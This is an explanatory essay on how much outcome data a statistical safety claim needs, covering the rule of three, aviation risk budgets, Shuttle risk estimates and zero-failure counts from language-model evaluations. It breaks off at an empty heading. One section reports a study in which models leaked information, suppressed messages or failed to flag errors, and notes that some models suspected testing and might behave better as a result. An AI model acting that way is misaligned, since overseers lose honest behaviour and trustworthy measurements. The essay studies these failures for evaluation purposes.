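# How Much Outcome Data a Statistical Safety Claim About an AI System Needs

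## What a statistical safety claim says

A statistical safety claim is a claim, made with a stated level of confidence, that a system fails no more often than a stated rate. Engineers have long used such claims for aircraft, nuclear plants and urban trains. They matter for AI because neural networks can't be repaired the way ordinary software can. When ordinary software fails a test, a programmer can look for the faulty code and fix it. A neural network learned its behaviour from examples and has no faulty line to find, and Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, argues that it will always have some shortcomings. A single wrong answer therefore shows very little about whether the network is safe enough to use. Misreading one image in 10,000 may be acceptable for its purpose and misreading one in ten may not be, so engineers have to measure how often it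 fails.

A statistical safety claim is based on outcome data, which are records of what the system did in use or in a test (failures, harms, crashes) and how much it was used. The amount of use is called exposure and is measured in miles, hours, conversations or task attempts. Exposure matters because four crashes in a thousand miles is a much higher rate than four in ten million. Certification is the formal decision by a regulator, an outside assessor or the developer that a claim has enough support to rely on.

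### The six parts of a claim

The claim "this version, in this domain, causes fewer than one serious failure per million uses, with 95% confidence" has six parts: a failure (here a "serious" one), a unit of exposure (one use), a rate (one in a million), a confidence level (95%), an operational profile and a system version. The operational profile is the distribution of situations that arise in real use, which "this domain" specifies rather vaguely. If any part is missing, two honest assessors can reach opposite verdicts from the same records.

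A statistical safety claim needs a definition of failure clear enough to decide whether a real event counts. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on aircraft systems, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), defines a "catastrophic" failure condition as one that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. AI systems rarely have such a clear definition. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor inside a driverless car that checks each planned manoeuvre and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening for no reason or by allowing something dangerous. Salako and Muhammad show that logs that record both simply as "failure" can produce dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously. It can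 also be hard to tell whether an event was a failure. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been pointless, so the assessor has to reconstruct what the car would have done without it.

The right unit of exposure depends on how the system can do harm. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give several examples. A rate per hour suits a controller that runs all the time. A reactor's emergency shut-down system sits idle until something else goes wrong, so the relevant measure is its chance of failing when called on. Flight-control electronics are most likely to fail dangerously at take-off and landing, so a rate per flight makes more sense than a rate per hour. The choice of unit can also make a system look safer. A chatbot that fails once in a million messages fails about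 once in 50,000 conversations if each conversation has twenty messages.

A statistical safety claim should quote an upper bound on the failure rate, because the true rate may be higher than the rate observed in the records. The upper bound is the highest failure rate that is still plausible given the data, at the stated confidence. Salako and Muhammad suppose a log of 50,000 decisions by their monitor, with two needless interventions and two missed dangers. The observed rate is one failure per 12,500 decisions. If the decisions are independent trials, the usual 95% bound is about one in 5,500. At that rate, the chance of four or fewer failures would be only 5%. If only the missed dangers count as failures, the bound is about one in 7,900. Quoting the bound matters most when the record has no failures, because the observed rate is then zero, while the 95% bound is roughly three divided by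 the number of trials.

A statistical safety claim should include the operational profile because a failure rate depends partly on the inputs. Pai (2025) points out in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that a trained network that no longer learns always gives the same answer to the same input, so its probability of failure depends on how often it receives inputs it gets wrong. Wiesbrock gives the example of an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs will report 94% accuracy, and a tester who uses the reverse mix will report 86%. In Germany, where the ratio of dogs to cats is about three to four, the accuracy in use would be 90.7%.

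The version matters because the records describe the software that produced them. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) treat thoroughly retraining a component or moving to another country as changes that can alter the failure rate. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose an AI certification scheme that requires a new certificate after any material update or change of domain.

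Salako and Muhammad's example covers most of this. It fixes the software at version 5.2 and the setting as signalised urban intersections, in dry daylight, at 10 to 15 metres per second, and it defines a trial and a failure. By contrast, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives a sample claim that a system is acceptable to deploy because its "risk score" of 0.18 is below an organisation's threshold of 0.25. As worded, that claim specifies no failure, exposure, confidence level or operational profile, so it is hard to see what observation could prove it wrong.

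### Two meanings of "95% confidence"

In the classical sense, a confidence level describes the test, specifically how rarely it would pass a system whose true failure rate is above the claimed bound. Zhao and colleagues explain that, for a record with no failures, 95% confidence in a bound means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%.

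In the Bayesian sense, "95% confidence" means a 95% probability that the system's failure rate is below the bound. To calculate this probability, the assessor starts with a prior, which is a set of probabilities assigned to the possible failure rates before seeing the data, and updates it on the outcomes. Zhao and colleagues call the two meanings of confidence "radically different", but note that people commonly base decisions on either.

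Suppose a test passes any system that gets through three million uses without a serious failure. A system that fails once per million uses on average will pass about 5% of the time, so a pass gives 95% classical confidence. Now suppose developers submit 1,000 systems, of which 100 almost never fail and 900 fail slightly more than once per million uses. The 100 good systems pass, and so do about 45 of the bad ones, so the probability that a system that passed is good is 100/145, or 69%. With the same test, that probability would be 17% if only ten of the 1,000 systems were good, and 95% if half were, which happens to match the classical confidence.

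The opposite swap is just as risky, because a Bayesian figure can depend almost entirely on the prior. Littlewood and Strigini imagine an assessor who has watched a program run for 1,000 hours without failure and concludes that it has a 50% chance of surviving another million. In one of their worked cases, the assessor must have given it a 46% chance before the test began, so the 1,000 hours added about four percentage points.

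Littlewood and Strigini prefer the Bayesian approach anyway, because it gives the probability of the event people care about. They say the two approaches generally agree to within a factor of ten unless the assessor starts with very strong beliefs. That may be close enough for a rough judgement, but it helps little when a certification depends on a factor of two or three.

People with statistical training make this mistake too. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including researchers, clinicians and statisticians. They found misunderstandings in every group. Participants often read a confidence interval as a range that contains the true value with the stated probability. Jerzy Neyman, who introduced confidence intervals in the 1930s, meant a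 procedure that captures the true value at the stated rate over many repetitions. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* calls the misreading the "Fundamental Confidence Fallacy" and says that people confuse what they know before seeing the data with what they know afterwards. A safety claim should therefore state which kind of confidence it uses and, if it is Bayesian, the prior.

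### Choosing the rate, and showing that a system meets it

Whether one serious failure per million uses is acceptable depends on who bears the harm and what people get in return, so testing cannot settle it. Levy and Perl compare the choice to setting a speed limit, where a society accepts the remaining accidents for the sake of mobility. In their scheme, a public authority sets the acceptable failure probability before testers measure the system against it. They also say that no major regulatory framework for AI, including the EU AI Act, states acceptable risk in numbers. California's new rules for driverless vehicles use "unreasonable risk" as a central standard but do not define it, as the law firm Covington notes in *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

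The British government's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) shows how hard it is to choose a standard. The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, had earlier proposed three options for self-driving cars: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer than the average driver overall. All respondents agreed that the cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed beyond that. The government's draft picks "careful and competent" and attaches no number, partly because early deployments will be too small to show whether a vehicle has met one. But how much risk to accept is a question of values, and a lack of evidence should not settle it. A numerical target would tell the public what risk it is accepting, even if nobody could verify yet that vehicles met it. Littlewood and Strigini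 similarly reject the claim that unverifiable targets are meaningless.

Civil aviation did choose a number. The probability of each catastrophic failure condition should be on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less, which is one in a billion. Levy and Perl describe this limit as the product of decades of expert deliberation. The FAA's own history of it is humbler. In the 1960s the British authority that was certifying Concorde took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours. It roughly estimated that a tenth of them came from the aircraft's systems, which gave a limit of 10⁻⁷ for all such causes together. Adding up every hazard to check that total was impractical. So the authority assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally:

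10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The FAA has kept the value because aircraft designed under the whole approach have proved acceptably safe in service.

Littlewood and Strigini apply the limit to a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. A system that just meets the limit has about a 0.1 chance of causing at least one catastrophic failure in that fleet. (These figures imply 100 million flight hours, or about 3,300 hours per aircraft per year.) They find that reasonable, given that an aircraft has many such systems. If all 100 assumed failure conditions were exactly at their limits, the expected number of catastrophic failures in the same fleet would be about ten. The FAA says, however, that its figures are not accident-rate goals. Its verbal standard is stricter, and defines an "extremely improbable" failure as one that nobody expects to happen during the whole operating life of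 all aircraft of the type.

Engineers show that an aircraft meets the limit by calculating the probability from component failure rates and the ways those failures can combine, not by flying a billion hours. The FAA does not accept the number alone. No single failure may lead to catastrophe, and a calculated 10⁻⁹ is not sufficient if experience indicates that the failure condition can occur. The FAA may also treat a result up to three times the limit as "on the order of" it. The figure often borrowed in AI proposals is therefore a design budget, and it lacks a confidence level, one of the six parts of a statistical claim. For conventional software, Pai explains, the aviation guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities and call for a rigorous development process instead. Pai expects regulators to require numerical targets for learned components, even though other aircraft software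 has not had to meet them.

### Evidence before, during and after release

Assessors can gather outcome data before certification, during a limited release, or in ordinary use afterwards. California's rules for driverless vehicles involve all three. Before applying for commercial deployment, the maker of a light vehicle must complete 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Heavy vehicles must complete 500,000 miles in each phase. The maker must also submit a safety case, which is a structured argument that the vehicle is safe, and the rules require reports on collisions, system failures and miles travelled.

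Data from before certification are available when the decision is due, but there are usually few of them, and many come from simulators, test tracks or cars with a human ready to take over. Even if all of California's 100,000 miles were crash-free and counted equally, the 95% upper bound on the crash rate would be about one per 33,000 miles. A limited release gives data from real use, but only in chosen places and modest amounts. The British government doubts that its pilots will be large enough for statistically significant conclusions in the short to medium term.

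Ordinary use after certification supplies by far the most exposure, under the actual operational profile. These data can confirm a claim or force its withdrawal, but they cannot justify the original decision because a minister deciding whether to authorise a vehicle does not have them yet. Collision figures also lag behind events, so by the time they arrive the public has already been exposed to the risk, and the developer may have replaced the software the claim was about.

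## How many trials without a failure a bound requires

The best record a system can have before certification is one with no failures. Such a record also supports a given bound with the fewest trials, because each failure means the tester needs more.

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, so a failure on one makes a failure on the next neither more nor less likely. The chance of getting through one trial is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% classical confidence that the failure rate is below p, that chance must be at most 5%:

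(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The numerator is −2.996, and for small p the denominator is almost exactly −p, so n must be at least about 3/p. Equivalently, n trials without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces the rule to a 1983 medical article called "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?"

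| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials for 95% confidence | Clean trials for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | about 4.6 million |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | about 4.6 billion |

Raising the confidence level takes far fewer extra trials than lowering the bound. Going from 95% to 99% confidence takes about half as many trials again, while a bound ten times lower takes ten times as many. So a tester who is short of data gains little by accepting less confidence. Even 50% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a billion takes almost 700 million trials without a failure.

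The 95% column also gives the number of trials needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, if the system fails at the stated rate. A tester who runs 500 trials on a system that fails once in 10,000 will probably see no failures. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, point out that finding a failure shows only that failure is possible, and that searching without finding one doesn't give a failure rate either. Readers of a safety report that found no failures can't calculate a bound unless it also gives the number of trials.

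The same calculation works for a system that runs continuously. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, consider a program that takes K inputs an hour and fails on each with probability p. Its chance of failing within t hours is 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt), which is very close to 1 − e^(−Kpt). Hours can therefore replace trials, and a bound of 10⁻⁹ per hour takes about three billion hours without a failure, or roughly 342,000 years for one copy of the system. They assume that p stays constant. If it changes during a flight, they say, testers need even more data because they must measure it separately at each stage.

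### Allowing for failures

A failure during the test does not make a bound impossible. With k failures, the 95% upper bound is the rate at which a system would have only a 5% chance of failing k times or fewer. For one failure and a small p, the condition is

e^(−np) × (1 + np) = 0.05.

The 1 in the brackets accounts for a clean record and the np for exactly one failure. The solution is np = 4.74, so one failure raises the bound from 3.00/n to 4.74/n. The multiplier is 6.30 for two failures, 7.75 for three and 9.15 for four. Dividing 9.15 by 50,000 gives the earlier bound of one in 5,500 for a driving monitor with four failures in 50,000 decisions.

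As failures accumulate, the bound gets closer to the observed rate, falling from 2.6 times that rate after three failures to 1.7 times after ten and about 1.2 times after a hundred. The failure rate is therefore much easier to measure precisely for a system that fails fairly often than for one that almost never does.

A tester can decide in advance how many failures to allow. The table shows how many trials each choice requires when the limit is one failure in 1,000 trials. The last two columns give the chance that a system passes if its true failure rate is half the limit or a tenth of it.

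| Failures allowed | Multiplier | Trials for a limit of 1 in 1,000 | Pass chance at half the limit | Pass chance at a tenth of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 2,995 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4.74 | about 4,740 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 6.30 | about 6,290 | 39% | 97% |
| 3 | 7.75 | about 7,750 | 46% | 99% |

### How often a safe system passes

A system that meets the limit can still easily fail the shortest test, shown in the first row of that table. The test is just long enough that a system exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing. A system with half that failure rate passes with probability 0.05^(1/2), or 22%, and one with a tenth of it passes with probability 0.05^(1/10), or 74%. To have a 95% chance of passing, a system would need a failure rate about 58 times lower than the limit.

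Butler and Finelli use the standard terms "producer's risk" for the chance of rejecting a good system and "consumer's risk" for the chance of accepting a bad one. The rule of three fixes the consumer's risk at 5% and does not account for the producer's risk.

A test needs much more data if it must rarely pass a system at the limit and also rarely reject a better one. Suppose a tester wants to pass 95% of systems that fail at half the limit, but only 5% of systems at the limit. The test then needs about 31 divided by the limit in trials, roughly ten times the minimum for a test that allows no failures, and must allow up to 22 failures. For a limit of one in 1,000, that means about 31,400 trials, in which the better system would fail about 16 times on average. Testers can accept that many failures when a failure is a rude answer or a crash in a simulator, but not when it kills someone.

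Failing the shortest test is therefore weak evidence that a system is unsafe. A developer whose system fails once in 2,995 trials may reasonably believe that it meets the limit and ask to repeat the test, but a certifier who freely allows repeats will eventually pass unsafe systems too.

### The chance of surviving a further period

Littlewood and Strigini approach the problem from the Bayesian side. If a system has run for t₀ hours without failing, what is the chance that it will run for another t hours? They start with a prior that treats every possible failure rate λ as equally plausible. After t₀ clean hours, the probability density for λ becomes t₀e^(−λt₀). A system with failure rate λ survives a further t hours with probability e^(−λt), and averaging this over the possible values of λ gives

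chance of surviving a further t hours = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failing, it has a 99.9% chance of running one more hour without failing, a 50% chance of running another 1,000, and about a 0.1% chance of running another million. A failure-free run therefore supports a 50% chance that the system will run equally long again without failing. If an assessor wants the median time to failure to be 10⁹ hours and has no other grounds for confidence, the system must first run for 10⁹ hours without failing.

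With this prior, there is also a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 3/t₀. The Bayesian and classical bounds happen to be the same number here, although they mean different things.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that the prior is rather unrealistic. It gives the range from one to two failures an hour as much weight as the range from zero to one, and few engineers would believe that of a finished aircraft controller. They also try a more common prior for representing ignorance, but it doesn't work when no failures are observed, because the resulting probabilities don't add up to one. An assessor who can justify a more favourable prior on other grounds needs fewer failure-free hours.

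### Fixing faults and voting between versions

Developers usually fix each fault as it appears during testing, and statistical models called reliability growth models can project the improvement forward. This might seem a quicker route to a very low failure rate.

Littlewood and Strigini apply one of these models to test data from a command and control system. After the 40th failure, the program had run for 6,380 units of time and its estimated mean time to the next failure was 289. After the 130th, it had run for 74,364 units and the estimate was 1,054. The estimate improved less than fourfold while the total running time grew almost twelvefold. The running time needed to reach the estimate therefore rose from about 22 times the estimate to about 70 times.

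The likely reason is that faults differ in how often they cause errors. The frequent ones show up first and get fixed. The rarer ones take longer to find, and fixing them improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only way they see to rule that out is another long run without failure.

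Butler and Finelli reach the same conclusion by extrapolating from six programs in an earlier experiment. They fit a straight line to the logarithm of each program's failure rate and extend it to 10⁻⁹ per hour, generously assuming that the program handles only one input a minute. One program failed on 98% of inputs at first and on about 0.08% after five rounds of repair. Its developers would have to remove 17 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 22 billion test cases, or 42 years of testing at a thousand times normal speed. For the other five programs, the figure is between 19 and 66 years. At more typical speeds of 10,000 to 100,000 inputs an hour, it rises to tens or hundreds of thousands of years. Six data points are a poor basis for a projection across so many orders of magnitude, but Butler and Finelli's argument doesn't depend on its accuracy, because even if the model were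 right, developers couldn't wait for the last bug to appear.

Redundancy looks more promising. Three teams can each write a version of the program, and the system can use the majority's output. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, at least two of the three will fail on the same run only about three times in a trillion runs. Testers could measure each version's one-in-a-million failure rate and calculate the system's rate from it.

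The calculation assumes that the versions fail independently, and Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible test can establish this at such low failure rates. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. Programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, independence would imply about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ joint failures an hour. If the real joint rate were 10⁻⁷, a century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and the calculated rate would be too low by a factor of more than 300.

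### No fixed numerical ceiling

Later writers often cited Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper as if it had set a numerical limit on what anyone can validate, usually a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reply that they set no such limit. Their 1993 paper does mention 10⁻⁴, but as a British nuclear industry guideline for the lowest failure probability that a risk assessment could assume for safety-critical software. That may be how the confusion started.

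They argue that the limit depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing someone can pay for. They write that it would be absurd to claim the same limit for a nuclear protection system of a few lines of code and for air traffic control. They are still worried about the targets. The protection system for a proposed British reactor had to fail no more than once in a billion demands, while the target for the Sizewell B reactor twenty years earlier had been one in ten million. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets the newer target takes three billion demands without a failure, and the older one takes 30 million.

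By 2011, computers had also become fast enough to simulate far longer tests. Littlewood and Strigini welcome this, but say other doubts then matter more. The test harness, which feeds inputs to the program, may be faulty, and so may the oracle, which checks whether each output is correct. These doubts limit what extra trials can achieve. If the oracle misses half of all failures at random, the correct upper bound is 6/n instead of 3/n. If it cannot detect some kind of failure, no number of trials without a reported failure can bound how often that kind occurs.

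### What a zero count shows about a language model

Trials of language models cost little enough that researchers can run hundreds of thousands of them, usually with another model judging the outcomes. In *Propensity Inference*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) collected 628,653 samples from 23 models in 11 simulated workplaces. In each workplace, the model could do something people would disapprove of, such as leaking information or suppressing a message. In many combinations of model and workplace, the model never did it.

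These zeros would all appear as 0% in a chart, but they support very different bounds. Claude Opus 4.5, as a company's email assistant, leaked information in 0 of 503 runs of one scenario, which gives a 95% upper bound of about one in 168. GPT-5.2 leaked in 0 of 2,172 runs of a similar scenario, for a bound of about one in 725. The largest number of runs without a failure in the study is 3,611, by Llama 4 Scout as a spam filter that never misclassified a security alert about an AI as spam, and this gives a bound of about one in 1,200. The smallest is 122, by OpenAI's o1 in one of the message-suppression scenarios, which gives a bound of only about one in 41.

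The record is consistent with a failure rate as high as the bound of one in 725. At that rate, a model that handled 10,000 such situations a day would leak information about 14 times a day.

The bounds also apply only to the situations the researchers created. The first versions of the tests typically produced no unsanctioned behaviour, so Järviniemi and colleagues modified them until some appeared. They also made conflicts between the AI's goals and people's goals much more common than they would be in a typical office. These choices probably make the tests harsher than ordinary use, but some models wrote that they suspected they were being tested, and that suspicion could make them behave better than usual.

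GPT-5's results show that a clean record in one setting guarantees little about another. It had no failures in ten of the eleven scenarios, and pooling those 5,309 runs gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about one in 1,770 for that mixture of scenarios. In the eleventh, GPT-5 had to compile a review and flag an incorrect automated decision, and it failed to do so in 678 of 2,248 runs, or 30%. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that some of these failures may reflect confusion about the task, but they still count as failures under the study's definition.

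Another difficulty is deciding what counts as a trial. Test writers often produce prompts from a few templates, and near-copies aren't fully independent trials because a model that refuses one is likely to refuse the others. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey sampling, which divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a family of near-copies and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. A benchmark of 520 prompts then provides about as much information as 153 independent ones, and the upper bound after a run with no failures rises from about 0.6% to about 2%. Kaur calls this a rough guide and recommends modelling the correlation directly for a formal bound.

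According to Anthropic's report on Claude 2, four of 328 test prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the report does not give the number of harmful responses. As Kaur notes, readers can estimate how many prompts are dangerous but not how often a user would receive a harmful response.

### Evidence in bits

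Kaur also asks how far a test result should change someone's mind. The method compares the hypothesis that a model's harm rate is p with the hypothesis that it is half of p. Kaur chose half because a 50% reduction is the improvement that safety reports claim most often. Dividing the probability of the result under one hypothesis by its probability under the other gives the likelihood ratio, the factor by which the result should change the odds between them. Kaur expresses this factor in bits. One bit doubles or halves the odds, two bits change them fourfold, and zero bits leave them unchanged.

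For a clean run of n independent prompts, the likelihood ratio is

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ.

The table gives Kaur's results for 520 prompts, the size of a widely used public benchmark called AdvBench.

| Higher harm rate (p) | Evidence from a clean run | Evidence from exactly one harmful output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3.78 bits for the lower rate | 2.77 bits for the lower rate |
| 1 in 200 | 1.88 bits for the lower rate | 0.88 bits for the lower rate |
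| 1 in 1,000 | 0.38 bits for the lower rate | 0.63 bits for the higher rate |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.04 bits for the lower rate | 0.96 bits for the higher rate |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.004 bits for the lower rate | almost 1 bit for the higher rate |

When harm is common, a run with no harmful outputs is strong evidence against the higher of two candidate harm rates. A model with a harm rate of one in 100 would produce about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts on average, so seeing none would be surprising. Someone who initially thought rates of one in 100 and one in 200 were equally likely should then give the higher rate a probability of about 7%.

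At one in 100,000, a clean run is almost certain under both hypotheses, with a probability of 99.5% at the higher rate and 99.7% at the lower one. It is barely evidence, because the benchmark is so unlikely to detect the harm at either rate. Someone who gave the higher rate a 50% probability should lower it to about 49.9% after a clean run, but raise it to about 67% after one harmful output.

A clean run and a single harmful output are equally strong evidence when p is about one in 750. Kaur concludes that the clean run is stronger above that rate and the harmful output is stronger below it, and uses this to argue against dismissing safety benchmarks as worthless. The conclusion is right but easy to misread. As Kaur notes, when p is above about one in 375, a single harmful output also favors the safer hypothesis, because the riskier one predicts more harmful outputs. At one in 100, then,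 both results favor the safer hypothesis, and the clean run just favors it more strongly. The two results favor opposite hypotheses, with the clean run as the stronger evidence, only when p is between about one in 750 and one in 375.

A single harmful output can provide at most one bit of evidence for the higher rate because the comparison is with half that rate. If the alternative were a model a hundred times safer, one harmful output could provide more than six bits, and the crossing point would move to about one in 220. A clean run would still be weak evidence about rare harms. Even if the alternative were a perfectly safe model, 520 prompts without a harmful output would provide less than 0.01 bits about a harm rate of one in 100,000.

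The same formula gives the number of prompts needed for a chosen amount of evidence. If a regulator starts with even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, a run without failures has to shift the odds by a factor of 100. That takes 915 prompts if the higher rate is one in 100, 9,204 if it is one in 1,000 and 92,097 if it is one in 10,000. These figures are about three times those from the rule of three, partly because the regulator wants stronger evidence and partly because distinguishing a system from one half as risky is harder than ruling out a high rate.

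Kaur assumes that a benchmark could feasibly contain at most 100,000 independent prompts. With that many, a run without a failure can halve the odds only if the higher harm rate is above about one in 70,000. This assumed limit looks low for automated testing, given that Järviniemi and colleagues collected six times as many samples. Raising it to a million would lower the threshold to about one in 700,000, but even a million prompts would be too few for rarer harms.

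A more skilled test can provide more evidence per trial. Suppose a team of expert attackers would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. One failed full attempt then provides 3.17 bits of evidence, about as much as 4,400 ordinary prompts when the higher harm rate is one in 1,000. But if the team would also succeed against 85% of safe models, five failed attempts together provide only 2.92 bits. A failed attack is therefore highly informative only if the attack succeeds much more often against dangerous models than against safe ones. Kaur's percentages are illustrations, and measuring the real ones requires trying the attack on a model known to be dangerous. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost none report how often their attacks succeed against them.

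## Safety figures issued on little evidence, and what happened next

Organisations have often published risk estimates far lower than their records of use could support. In a few cases, the best known being the Space Shuttle, there have since been enough outcomes to check the estimates.

### The Space Shuttle

The Shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew when Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch in January 1986. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official accident report, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that working engineers at NASA had put the chance of such a loss at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers had put it at 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

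The 24 safe flights gave a 95% upper bound of about 12% on the loss rate, or one loss in every eight or nine flights. Supporting the managers' figure at the same confidence would have taken about 300,000 flights without a loss. The record also could not settle the disagreement between the managers and the engineers. The chance of 24 safe flights was 79% if the engineers were right and nearly 100% if the managers were right, a ratio of less than 1.3. The loss on the 25th flight was 1,000 times as likely under the engineers' figure as under the managers'.

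NASA had better evidence than its own 24 flights. The range safety officer, Louis Ullian, had reviewed the history of solid-fuel rockets, the type used as Shuttle boosters, and found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights. Many of those were early failures of new designs. Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was more reasonable for a mature rocket, and that special care could bring it below 1 in 100, but not to 1 in 1,000. Each Shuttle had two boosters, so even at 1 in 100 per booster, the chance of at least one failure in 25 flights was about 40%.

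NASA officials objected that those rockets were unmanned, and that for a manned vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or ought to be. Jones describes a similar episode in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*. NASA needed a risk study because the Shuttle was to carry a probe containing plutonium. The analysts found a historical booster failure rate of about 1 in 40, but NASA "decided to assume" 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000. The Los Angeles Times reported in *NASA Estimate of Rocket Risk Disputed* that, weeks before the accident, a federal review panel had settled on 1 in 1,000 for a booster failure and told NASA it could not stretch its analysis to reach 1 in 100,000.

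Jones, who works at NASA, traces the managers' distrust of such calculations to the Apollo programme. An early analysis erred in the opposite direction, giving Apollo a less than 5% chance of success. NASA's administrator feared that the numbers would do "irreparable harm" and stopped the risk assessments. Apollo then landed six crews on the Moon and brought them all home. Managers concluded that failure calculations were too pessimistic and that careful design mattered more, but one badly wrong forecast was also little evidence for that conclusion.

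Engineers also had warnings that don't show up in a count of lost Shuttles. On several earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints. On one flight the erosion went a third of the way to the depth at which a ring had failed in a test, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not meant the rings to erode at all. If a new bridge cracks a third of the way through a beam under its ordinary load, he wrote, it has no safety factor, because the design has already failed. Officials also predicted erosion with a formula, but they had obtained it by fitting a curve to scattered data, and some of the points lay at twice the predicted value.

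Some officials also tried to narrow the definition of failure. The FAA counts a crack in a turbine blade as a failure, and cracks kept appearing in the blades of the Shuttle's main engines. NASA limited the blades to 1,375 seconds at full power, although testers had already found a crack at that running time. The officials then proposed counting only a complete fracture as a failure, and Feynman noted that no engine had yet failed by that definition.

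The main engines did have a substantial failure record, with about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 of them in the first half of that time. Engineers at the NASA centre responsible estimated the chance of an engine failure at 1 in 300 per mission, the manufacturer at 1 in 10,000, and management again at 1 in 100,000. A mission took about 500 seconds, so the second half of the record amounts to 250 missions by a single engine, with three failures. That gives a 95% upper bound of about 1 in 32 on the chance of failure per engine per mission. This is probably too high as a bound on the chance of losing the vehicle, because a Shuttle could survive some engine failures and engineers had fixed many of the faults, but it is still about 3,000 times the management figure.

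The Shuttle flew 135 missions and lost two, a rate of about 1 in 68. If the true risk had been 1 in 100,000 per flight, the chance of two or more losses would have been less than one in a million. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used NASA's latest risk model and 30 years of flight experience to estimate the risk at each stage. It put the risk at 1 in 12 for the first flight and about 1 in 10 for the flights leading up to Challenger. (A press account at collectSPACE gives 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights.) These estimates range from about 8% to 11%, within the 12% upper bound that anyone could have calculated in January 1986.

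These figures are also estimates from a model, and they may be somewhat high. If the risk were 1 in 10 per flight, the chance of 24 safe flights would be only 8%, so either the early crews were lucky or the true risk was lower. Even if the estimate is too high, it is close enough to rule out 1 in 100,000.

Hamlin also found that the risk hardly fell during the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes. It fell in steps after the accidents, and it could also rise. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, report that when a workplace rule led NASA to stop using Freon to apply foam to the fuel tank, more debris hit the Shuttle and the risk of losing a crew rose by about 80%. The Shuttle then flew for years without a loss, until foam destroyed Columbia in 2003. Combining the flights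 before and after the change into one record would have missed the increase in risk, because pooling assumes that the risk is constant.

Benjamin and colleagues took Hamlin's model and removed what NASA had learned from the two accidents. The actual risk just before Challenger's last flight was about five times what the remaining model gives. A thorough analyst in 1986 might therefore have estimated the risk at about 1 in 50, which is far closer than the managers' estimate but still too low, because nobody yet understood the largest dangers.

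### The Reactor Safety Study

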